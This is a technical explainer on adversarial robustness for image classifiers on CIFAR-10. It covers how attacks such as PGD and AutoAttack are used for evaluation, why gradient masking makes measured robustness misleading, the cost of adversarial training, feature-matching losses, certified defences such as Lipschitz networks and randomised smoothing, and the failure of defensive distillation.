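# Adversarial robustness without adversarial training: feature matching and self-distillation as defences, and where they fail

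## Attacks, robust accuracy and what counts as avoiding adversarial training

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when its input has been slightly altered to make it fail. Ordinary image classifiers have almost none. The leaderboard RobustBench lists a conventionally trained network that labels 94.78% of its test photographs correctly, but 0.0% when an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount people hardly notice. The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from freshly attacked images at every step. This improves robustness a good deal, but usually takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

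Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes that need less computation. Feature matching trains a network so that its internal activations agree across two versions of an image. Self-distillation trains a student network to imitate a teacher of the same architecture. Judging whether either method works takes care, because robust accuracy, the usual measure, depends on the attack used in the test.

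### The classifier and the threat model

An image classifier takes pixel values and returns one score per class. CIFAR-10, the small dataset behind most results in this field, has ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. The network transforms these numbers layer by layer. Its activations at some layer before the end are its features, and the ten final scores are its logits. The network predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities, with *p_i* proportional to exp(*z_i*). Training normally minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log *p_y*, where *y* is the true class. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network labels correctly.

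Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial sample for a correctly classified image *x* as a valid image *z* that is within distance ε of *x* but that the classifier labels differently. The threat model specifies the distance measure, the budget ε and what the attacker knows about the model. In the usual threat model, the attacker has the network's weights, distance is the largest change to any single colour value (the ℓ∞ norm), and ε is 8/255, where 255 is the maximum stored colour value. The attacker can therefore change all 3,072 colour values, each by up to about 3% of its range.

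Such a small budget is enough because the effects of changing each colour value add up. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, and the true class's logit lead over the runner-up changes by an average of 0.05 per unit change in one value. Moving one value by 8/255 then changes the lead by about 0.0016. If the network behaves roughly linearly over that range, moving all 3,072 values in the harmful direction reduces the lead by about 4.8, which is enough to erase a lead equivalent to odds of about 120 to 1 in favour of the right class.

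### One step of PGD

The attacker still has to find the harmful direction. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent, or PGD, the standard way of doing so. It starts at a random point within the budget and repeats this update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

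Here *L* is the loss, θ the network's weights, α the step size and *S* the set of allowed perturbations. The gradient gives the direction in which moving each colour value raises the loss. The projection Π then brings the result back within the budget, which for this threat model means clipping each value.

This example shows one update to three colour values, with a step size of 2 and a budget of 8, both in units of 1/255. The gradients are invented.

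| Original value | Current value | Gradient of the loss | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 127 | +0.003 | 129 | 128 |
| 64 | 61 | −0.0001 | 59 | 59 |
| 251 | 254 | +0.02 | 256 | 255 |

The step moves the value in the top row 9 away from its original, so projection brings it back to 8 away. The middle value stays well within that limit. The last reaches the end of the colour scale and can go no further. The step is as large for the middle value as for the others, although its gradient is two hundred times smaller than the largest, because the step uses only the gradient's sign. This makes sense under this threat model, since each colour value has its own limit and changing one value less doesn't allow a larger change to another.

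The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an older and weaker attack that takes a single step of full size ε. Mądry and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD against the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

The network was the same in all three tests, so at most one of those figures could be its true robust accuracy, and probably none of them is. The true value is the share of test images for which *no* allowed perturbation produces a wrong label. A successful attack proves that an image doesn't count towards this share, but a failed attack may have missed a perturbation that works. Measured robust accuracy is therefore equal to or above the true value, and each further attack either lowers the estimate or leaves it unchanged. RobustBench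 lists a network from the same work with 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that covers every allowed perturbation. A few models have one. A small network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so the true value lies between the two, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. For a model without such a proof, only an upper bound is known, and a high figure may reflect a robust network or a weak attack.

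### The four parts of AutoAttack

Defenders who choose the attack used to test their own model partly determine the robust accuracy they report. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove that choice. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

The first is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. Croce and Hein had found that the outcome of ordinary PGD depends heavily on the step size. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a large step of 2ε to explore the allowed region. At planned checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the recent updates raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stalled, and then resumes from the best point found. It runs for 100 iterations, like the other gradient-based parts.

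Next comes the same procedure with another loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - z_y}{a - c}$$

Here *r* is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and *a* and *c* are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. The numerator is therefore the true class's lead over the highest wrong class, with the sign reversed. If the logits are 9, 5 and 1 and the true class has the 9, the loss is −4/8, or −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the loss unchanged. Cross-entropy does change with scale, and its gradient can vanish when a network's outputs are very confident. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that aims at one wrong class at a time and covers nine classes, which is every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

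The third part, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, whereas PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed budget. FAB succeeds if the perturbation it finds fits the budget. It uses the gradients of the logits directly, without a loss function, and Croce and Hein report that it appears to work on some models whose gradients defeat other attacks. It too targets nine classes.

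Square Attack, the last of the four, uses no gradients. It tries random changes to the image and keeps those that move the output scores closer to a misclassification, for up to 5,000 queries. It is usually the weakest of the four against a sound CIFAR-10 network. For example, the network from Mądry and colleagues keeps 53.10% accuracy under Square and 44.28% under the targeted DLR attack. Square is useful mainly as a check on the gradient attacks, because if it finds many adversarial samples on this dataset that they miss, something is wrong with the gradients.

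That condition is called gradient masking. The gradients vanish or mislead, so gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial samples exist within the threat model. An attacker can still find those samples by changing the loss, searching without gradients or computing the perturbation on another network (a transfer attack). Croce and Hein tested one model whose robust accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the DLR attack. Masking can also begin partway through training. Pan (2026) observed this nearly batch by batch in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, where robust accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while a ten-step attack broke the same model.

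### Adversarial training and its price

Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, the worst allowed perturbation δ for the current weights. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates the solution; the CIFAR-10 experiments used seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. Danskin's theorem gives some reason to expect this to work, because it shows that for smooth functions the gradient at the inner maximum can be used to lower the outer objective. Real networks violate the theorem's assumptions, but the method still works.

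Adversarial training is slow because each PGD step in its inner loop needs a forward and backward pass through the network. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, counted the gradient computations and concluded that training with *N* attack steps is typically *N* times slower than ordinary training. For the common ten-step attack, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put each training iteration at nine times the usual computation.

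But adversarial training does not require ten attack steps, so a defence promoted for needing less compute should also be compared with faster forms of adversarial training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reused the gradients that training computes anyway, and reported training 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods. Wong and colleagues returned to a single attack step from a random starting point, which makes an epoch (one pass through the data) take about as much compute as two ordinary ones. Their network trained in 12 minutes and kept 46.06% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack. Seven-step training with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.69%.

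Single-step adversarial training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to multi-step attacks can collapse to nearly nothing within one epoch while the network still resists the single-step attack it trains on. In one of Pan's runs, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%. To counter this, Pan monitors robust accuracy on held-out images and, when it drops, resets the weights to their running average. When this was combined with a loss that ties clean and adversarial logits together, none of four runs collapsed, and a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, the level a low-compute defence on a small network now has to match.

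Robust models also have lower clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench with conventionally trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture and found that the RobustBench models' clean accuracy was 7.59 percentage points lower on average. Papers on robustness rarely report this comparison.

The best robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard is 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy, from the large network of Bartoldson and colleagues. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks this network first. Bunzel instead ranks MeanSparse first, with 75.28% under AutoAttack. The rankings differ because RobustBench sorts models by their lowest accuracy under any known attack, and an attack adapted to MeanSparse reduces its accuracy to 73.10%. MeanSparse is the network of Bartoldson and colleagues with an extra operation inserted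 after training, and this operation did not improve robust accuracy under the adapted attack.

Training the leading network took 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, yet it still misclassifies about one attacked test image in four. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to a few hundred training runs to predict robustness from the size of the model and the amount and quality of the data. Predicted robustness levels off near 90%, so scaling up alone would not close the gap, and they estimate that even reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations. Part of the shortfall comes from the test itself. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that the network had misclassified, and from their answers the team judged 727 invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed the class on its label.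 The figure is rough, since the only human reviewers were three team members, but it suggests that 100% is the wrong ceiling for judging claims of robustness.

### How far a method avoids adversarial samples

Methods described as "without adversarial training" can differ greatly in how much their training depends on adversarial attacks. To classify a method, one can check first whether its training loop computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the *pixels*, and then whether such gradients were used to produce any network or dataset the loop relies on.

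Some methods use no such gradient at any stage. They train on clean images and on views of them, which are copies that have been blurred, cropped, filtered or given added noise, without choosing those changes to target the network's weaknesses. These methods avoid all the computation needed to generate attacks, but their robustness claims need the strongest evidence. The ten highest entries on RobustBench all use adversarial training or build on a network that did, so a comparable score from clean images alone would be remarkable, and gradient masking is the first thing to rule out.

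Other methods train the student only on clean images but have it imitate a robust teacher, a network that went through adversarial training earlier. The student's own training takes little compute, so this may be an excellent option for a builder who can download a robust teacher. But any robustness the student picks up from the teacher still derives from adversarial samples, so it is not evidence that robustness can arise without attacks. The same is true of training on images constructed with a robust network's help.

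Other methods match the features of a clean image with those of its adversarial counterpart, which is still adversarial training even if a paper's title suggests otherwise. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Feature Matching*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2020) match maps of the image regions that drive the prediction, and they call their method enhanced adversarial training. In *ProFeAT*, Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024) match features using a teacher that is not robust, so the student's robustness has to come from the attacks on it during training.

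Distillation methods can also involve adversarial training. In adversarial robustness distillation, a robust teacher guides a student that also trains on adversarial samples. *CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) then uses the trained student to improve the teacher, generating new perturbed images for that stage as well. Such a method can make a small network more robust, but it requires an inner loop of attacks during the student's training, which clean-image distillation is meant to avoid.

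## What a matching loss controls and what it leaves free

When training uses no attacks, something else in the loss has to make the network insensitive to small changes. In feature matching, this is a term that penalises differences between the network's responses to an image and to a view of it. Adding it to the cross-entropy loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[-\log p_y(x)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{v}\,D\big(h_\theta(x),\,h_\theta(v(x))\big)\Big]$$

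Here *v* is a randomly chosen view, *h* is the features at some layer (or the logits), *D* measures distance and λ is the weight on matching. In distillation, a fixed teacher's response to the clean image replaces *h_θ(x)*. For example, *Robust Few-shot Learning Without Using any Adversarial Samples* (Nayak, Rawal and colleagues, 2022) compares a teacher's logits on an image with a student's logits on a low-frequency copy, and subtracts their cosine similarity from the cross-entropy. The cross-entropy term is essential because a network that gives every image the same features would match perfectly but could not tell classes apart.

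### View, layer and distance

The choice of view determines the directions in which the loss restrains the network. A low-pass view differs from its image only in high spatial frequencies, so matching the two does not directly restrict the response to low-frequency perturbations. Cropping changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, but in a very specific way, so a network can tolerate cropping and still be sensitive to faint patterns. Noise points in a new direction each time, so it eventually covers all directions, but only restrains the network weakly in each.

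The choice of layer matters because agreement is never exact. Identical feature vectors would give identical logits, because the rest of the network would receive the same input. But if one feature differs by 0.01 and the next layer multiplies it by 500, a logit changes by 5. Matching the logits avoids this problem but leaves the earlier layers free, so two large changes in the features may cancel for the chosen view and not for another perturbation. Matching a teacher's outputs also leaves open how the student produces them. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) proves in a two-layer model that a student can memorise noise to match a robust teacher's confident outputs, although that student is trained on adversarial samples.

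Squared error, the simplest distance, depends on the scale of the features. A network can divide its features by 10 and multiply the next layer's weights by 10, which cuts the penalty by a factor of 100 without changing any prediction. Cosine similarity prevents this because it depends only on the angle between two vectors, but it leaves their lengths free, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) match perfectly. For logits, length affects confidence. The true class's lead can shrink from 20 in one view to 2 in another without increasing the cosine loss, and a lead of 2 is much easier to overturn.

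The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *p_i* log(*p_i*/*q_i*), compares the two sets of softmax probabilities. It barely changes when both are very confident in the same class. With two classes, if the correct class leads by 30 in the logits for the image and by 10 for the view, the divergence is still less than 0.001. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) passes all feature vectors in a batch through a fixed map, averages them separately for the images and the views, and measures the distance between the averages. The result does not depend on which view belongs to which image. If the view of a cat had the features of a ship image, and the view of that ship had the features of the cat image, MMD would be zero.

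All of these distances can be tiny even when the predicted label changes. For example, if a two-class network gives an image the logits (10, 9.9) and its view the logits (9.9, 10), the predicted label changes although each logit differs by only 0.1.

| Distance | Value for this pair | What can change at no cost |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.02 | Nothing, but rescaling the features lowers it |
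| One minus cosine | 0.00005 | The length of either vector |
| KL divergence | 0.005 | A constant added to every logit |
| MMD | 0 if another image in the batch makes the opposite move | Which view belongs to which image |

Whether a difference matters depends on the lead it has to overcome, and none of these distances takes the lead into account.

### An average over views and a worst case over the ball

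The matching term is an average over images and views. An average of 0.01 over a hundred images could mean a difference of 0.01 on each, or a difference of 1 on a single image and none on the rest. Robustness at an image *x* requires something much stricter, namely that the true class keeps its lead for every perturbation in the allowed region:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big[z_y(x+\delta)-\max_{j\ne y}z_j(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

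A low-pass view tests one point per image, often one outside this region, and the region has 3,072 dimensions.

A network can match randomly noised views of an image almost perfectly and still misclassify the image under attack. As Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), adversarial perturbations take little compute to find but rarely arise by chance unless they are large. In the earlier example of a lead that changes by 0.05 per unit change in each colour value, an attack of 8/255 removed 4.8 from the lead because all 3,072 effects had the same sign. If the signs are random instead, most of the effects cancel and the typical change is 0.05 × √3,072 × 8/255, or about 0.09. The attack changes the lead 55 times as much as typical noise of the same size per pixel.

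### Two pixels and a low-pass filter

Even perfect matching can reduce robustness. Take an image with two pixels (*a*, *b*) and a linear classifier with weights (3, −1), so the score is 3*a* − *b* and a positive score means class A. For simplicity, pixel values can be any real number. An attack of size *e* lowers *a* by *e* and raises *b* by *e*, which reduces the score by 4*e*.

The low-pass filter replaces both pixels with their mean. This has the same effect as splitting the weights into a low-frequency part (1, 1) and a high-frequency part (2, −2) and keeping only the first. The filtered score is *a* + *b*, and an attack of size *e* can now shift it by at most 2*e*. Flipping the label takes an attack the size of the score divided by 4 before filtering, and divided by 2 after.

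| Image | Score before | Attack needed before | Score after | Attack needed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 2.6 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Filtering halves the attacker's effect on both images. The flat image (0.5, 0.5) keeps its whole score and becomes twice as hard to attack. The image (0.9, 0.1) loses 1.6 of its score of 2.6, because most of the evidence for class A came from the contrast between its pixels, and it becomes easier to attack. Invariance to high frequencies makes an image harder to attack only if it reduces the attacker's effect by a larger proportion than it reduces the image's score.

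The training data also affect whether the matching term produces this invariance. The scores of the image (0.9, 0.1) and its view differ by 1.6, so squared error pushes the weights towards (1, 1). But a flat image is identical to its view, so a training set of only flat images would give a matching loss of zero with the weights still at (3, −1), and an attack of 0.25 would still succeed.

A sharp frequency cut-off, which Nayak and colleagues use, can make even a flat image less robust. Under a threat model that limits the change to each pixel to *e*, an attack can shift the score by up to *e* times the sum of the absolute weights. A sharp filter can increase that sum by spreading one weight over its neighbours. For four pixels in a ring with weights (1, 0, 0, 0), removing the highest frequency gives (¾, ¼, −¼, ¼), which raises the maximum shift from *e* to 1.5*e*. An image with 0.6 in every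 pixel still scores 0.6, but the attack size needed to flip its sign falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

### What would be enough: a margin and a limit on slope

A guarantee needs a limit on how fast the logits can change in any direction. Suppose that changing every colour value by at most ε can change each logit by at most *L*ε, where *L* is the network's Lipschitz constant. In the worst case, the true class's logit falls by *L*ε and a rival's rises by *L*ε. If *m*(*x*) is the true class's lead, or margin, the label cannot change as long as

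$$m(x)>2L\varepsilon,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \varepsilon<\frac{m(x)}{2L}$$

For a lead of 4.8 and the usual budget of 8/255, *L* must be below about 76. Brau and colleagues give the general form for other distance measures. For Euclidean distance (ℓ2, the square root of the summed squared changes), the factor of 2 becomes √2, because a change of fixed Euclidean length can't move both logits by the full amount.

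A large margin alone does not show that a model is robust, because multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both *m* and *L* by 100 and leaves the safe radius unchanged. Cross-entropy falls as the margin grows, regardless of *L*, while the matching term limits changes along the chosen views. Together they tend to favour a larger safe radius, but neither bounds *L*.

Feed-forward networks made of standard layers other than attention have a finite Lipschitz constant, but *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that computing it exactly is NP-hard. In practice, people multiply the constants of the individual layers, which gives a valid upper bound that can be far too large. For example, twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of about a million, and dividing a normal margin by a million leaves a certified radius too small to be useful.

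One solution is to build the network from layers whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, for instance by keeping each weight matrix orthogonal, so that it rotates or reflects its input without stretching it. Training must then produce large margins, which requires a suitable loss but no adversarial examples. A single forward pass gives the margin and hence the guaranteed radius. Such models are usually evaluated by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly with a guaranteed radius at least as large as the stated one. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

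The *LipNeXt* networks of Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) follow this design. The largest one they trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 million parameters and a clean accuracy of 92.7%. Its training data also included images generated by a diffusion model. The certificates use Euclidean distance, so the table below also gives the largest per-pixel budget that each radius is guaranteed to cover, calculated by dividing the radius by √3,072.

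| Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy | Per-pixel budget covered |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 81.7% | 0.65/255 |
| 72/255 | 68.6% | 1.3/255 |
| 108/255 | 55.8% | 1.9/255 |

These are strong results for a method that trains without adversarial samples, but the last row covers only about a quarter of the usual budget of 8/255. The full budget would require a Euclidean radius of 1.74. The conversion is conservative, and the network may well resist larger per-pixel changes than the certificate guarantees. On ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, Hu and colleagues certify 41.2% at radius 36/255. A separate model trained for radius 1 reaches 22.4% at that radius, with clean accuracy of only 41.0%.

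### From stability training to randomised smoothing

Stability training is the general matching loss with Gaussian noise as the view. The network learns the label from the clean image, while the matching term (often KL divergence) ties its output on a noisy copy to its output on the clean one. For weak noise with standard deviation σ and squared error on a single score, the expected penalty is approximately

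$$\sigma^2\,\|\nabla_x s(x)\|_2^2$$

so the method flattens the score around the training images. It limits the Euclidean length of the gradient. The attacker's leverage under the usual threat model is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, which can be 55 times as large. The approximation also holds only where the network is close to linear. Stability training therefore makes a network steadier under noise without certifying it against attacks.

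Randomised smoothing turns that steadiness into a certificate by changing how the classifier makes its prediction. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the base network on all of them and returns the most common label. Let *p* be the probability that the base network returns class A on a noisy copy. If *p* exceeds one half, the smoothed classifier returns A for every input within Euclidean distance

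$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of the original, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution.

The proof uses the worst base network that could have produced this *p*. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. This lowers the probability of A most when the network returns A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The probability of A after the move is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than *R*. For every other network with the same *p*, the probability is at least as high, so the guarantee holds regardless of the base network's internals. The guarantee is another case of the margin bound, with Φ⁻¹(*p*) as the margin and 1/σ as the limit on slope.

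With σ = 0.25 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58, if 99% of noisy copies get label A, and 0.32 if only 90% do. The radius of 0.58 covers a per-pixel budget of about 2.7/255. To reach 1.74 with σ = 0.5, half the colour range, the base network would have to give label A to about 99.97% of copies. Because *p* can only be estimated from a finite number of votes, the certificate uses a lower confidence limit. Even 100,000 unanimous votes establish only that *p* is at least 0.99993 (with 99.9% confidence), which limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

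Ordinary training doesn't prepare the base network for the noise used in smoothing. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for earlier smoothing methods with and without noisy images in training. It measures the radius as the sum of absolute pixel changes, a weaker guarantee than the same radius in Euclidean distance. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, smoothing with Laplace noise certifies 55.7% of images after training on noisy copies and 10.6% without such training, about the rate of random guessing among ten classes. With uniform noise, the figures are 69.8% and 10.2%.

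Another option is to remove the noise before classification and leave the classifier unchanged. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) places a pre-trained diffusion model in front of a pre-trained ImageNet classifier with 88.6% accuracy. But a builder who wants to avoid adversarial samples entirely would need to check how each smoothing result was obtained. On CIFAR-10, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that a method trained on attacks against the smoothed classifier has the best certified accuracy at radii below 0.50, and the paper's own gains at 0.75 and 1.00 also come from an adversarial objective.

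*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that smoothing and Lipschitz networks are the leading methods for Euclidean perturbations, and that converting smoothing's Euclidean guarantees can also give state-of-the-art per-pixel ones. The two methods differ most in how much computation they need at inference. A Lipschitz network gives a certain guarantee from one forward pass, whereas smoothing gives a probabilistic one from a vote over many noisy copies of the input. Smoothing has an advantage for matching-based defences because it works with any base network. If the defence has made the network more stable under noise, the certified radius will be larger.

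### Ordinary training can settle on a non-robust network

Several theorems prove, in settings simple enough to analyse completely, that cross-entropy need not favour robust solutions even when they exist. When it does not, robustness is harder to achieve with a matching loss.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies two-layer networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The data are *d*-dimensional vectors of length √*d* with two possible labels. The vectors must be nearly orthogonal, and there can be at most about *d* of them if they are exactly orthogonal, or about √*d* if they are random. A robust network exists for such data. It gives each training example its own unit, with a threshold that makes the unit output zero for all other examples, and changing the network's prediction on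 any example takes a perturbation whose length grows like √*d*.

Gradient training finds a different network. With logistic or exponential loss and vanishingly small steps, it approaches a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the size of the weights while giving every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Vardi and colleagues prove that every such solution is non-robust. Adding a single vector to the examples in one class and subtracting it from those in the other changes the predicted class of every training example. When there are on the order of *d* almost orthogonal examples, the vector's length stays bounded as *d* grows.

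Their worked example shows why small weights are a problem. It has *d* orthogonal examples, half of them in each class. In the robust network, thresholds keep each example well short of activating the units that belong to the others, and flipping a label takes a perturbation of length √*d*/2, or about 28 for *d* = 3,072. Without the thresholds, smaller weights can give the same scores, but each example sits exactly where all the other units begin to respond. A perturbation can then slightly activate half of them at once, and a length of 2.8 is enough to flip the label, whatever *d* is.

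The theorem covers only small training sets, and only robustness on the training examples. The experiments used larger sets, with up to *d*^1.5 random examples. At least 92% of the examples lay on or near the margin, and one short perturbation flipped them all. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

Other settings give more favourable results. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) report in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* that Min and Vidal proved gradient training finds robust solutions for certain clustered data if the ReLU is replaced with a polynomial version. The paper's own result is that gradient descent approaches the most robust boundary for a network with two ReLU units and two training points. For almost every starting point, however, the remaining distance shrinks only as 1/ln(*t*) after *t* steps. Halving it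 means squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion, so training would never reach the robust solution in practice.

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) identifies a different cause of non-robustness. It assumes that each input combines a few active features out of a large number *d* of orthogonal features, and that the label depends on a weighted sum of the active ones. A two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent on clean data then reaches almost perfect clean accuracy and almost zero robust accuracy. Neither more data nor weight decay helps. Many units learn one feature well but also pick up a trace of all the others, which the paper calls a dense mixture. The combined effect of these traces is small on clean inputs, where few features are active, but becomes large when an attacker adds a small amount of every feature at once.

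In this model, adversarial training removes the dense mixtures that clean training leaves in the weights and changes little else. A matching loss would have to remove the same mixtures to have the same effect. Gaussian noise is poorly suited to this because a random direction in many dimensions is almost orthogonal to any given mixture. A view that varied many weak features together would be better suited, but designing one without gradients requires knowing what the features are.

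More detailed labels can also improve robustness. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, consider *k* clusters of data with orthogonal centres, divided between two classes. When a two-layer ReLU network is trained on the two class labels, each unit learns the average of the cluster centres in its class. The network classifies clean data almost perfectly, but fails under perturbations about √*k* times smaller than the best possible network could withstand. If the labels identify the cluster instead, the same kind of training learns each centre separately, and the network's robustness is within a constant factor of the best possible.

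The proof requires the dimension to grow at least as fast as *k*¹⁰, which for ten clusters suggests something like ten billion pixel values, although the same averaging appeared in a simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues merged the ten classes into two groups of five and compared networks trained on the two group labels with networks trained on all ten. The networks trained on ten labels were more accurate on the two-group task under PGD with a Euclidean budget. The improvement is from a very low base, since ordinary ten-class training gives almost no robustness at the usual budget, but it suggests that more detailed training targets can improve robustness somewhat without using attacks in training. A teacher's output probabilities are more detailed than a single label, but a teacher trained on coarse labels may already have averaged the features.

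## Distilling a network's own softened outputs

Another network's outputs can provide more detailed targets. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained a student on the output probabilities of a teacher with the same architecture, a method they called defensive distillation. It needs no adversarial samples and only one extra training run. In the first tests it stopped nearly every attack, but less than a year later Carlini and Wagner showed that those attacks had failed for numerical reasons.

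### Training at a high temperature and predicting at temperature 1

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a smaller one. It uses a softmax with an extra parameter, the temperature *T*:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At temperature 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. The logits (6, 2, 0) give probabilities of 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002 at temperature 1, but 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 at temperature 10. Defensive distillation has four steps:

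1. Train a teacher on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at temperature *T*.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at temperature *T*, and record its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a student with the same architecture on the soft labels, also at temperature *T*.
4. Deploy the student with the temperature set back to 1.

A soft label carries information about similar classes. For a badly written 7, the teacher might assign a probability of 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 1. Papernot and colleagues expected such labels to keep the student from becoming overconfident and to make its outputs change more smoothly around the training images.

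They acknowledged a difficulty with this reasoning. The student's loss is lowest when its probabilities exactly match the teacher's, so perfect training would produce a copy of the teacher, including its weaknesses. Any benefit from the soft labels would have to come from imperfect training.

### The first tests

Papernot and colleagues tested nine-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which uses the network's gradients to choose a few pixel values and changes them by a large amount. The attack could change at most 112 values per image, about 14% of those in an MNIST image. They ran it on 100 test images, once for each of the nine wrong labels, making 900 attempts per network.

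| Training temperature | Attack success on MNIST | Attack success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature tested. A follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

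In the row for temperature 1, the distilled student was about as easy to attack as an undistilled network, and slightly easier on CIFAR-10. This suggests that the soft labels did not provide the protection. It appeared only when the student was trained at one temperature and deployed at another.

The gradients that the attack relies on were another warning sign. On the CIFAR-10 network distilled at temperature 100, their average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images, compared with only 8 images on the undistilled network. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother model, but they had run the experiments in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸.

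### How saturation hides the gradient

The theoretical case for the defence rested on the derivative of the softmax output with respect to a pixel value *x_k*:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_k}=\frac{1}{T}\,p_i\sum_j p_j\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_k}-\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_k}\right)$$

If the logits stay fixed, a higher temperature makes this derivative smaller. Papernot and colleagues expected training to build this lower sensitivity into the weights, so that it would remain when the temperature was set back to 1.

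During training, however, the loss depends only on *z*/*T*, so the network learns logits about *T* times as large as it otherwise would. When the temperature goes back to 1, they are no longer divided by *T*. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of an MNIST image's logits added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and to 482 for one distilled at temperature 100.

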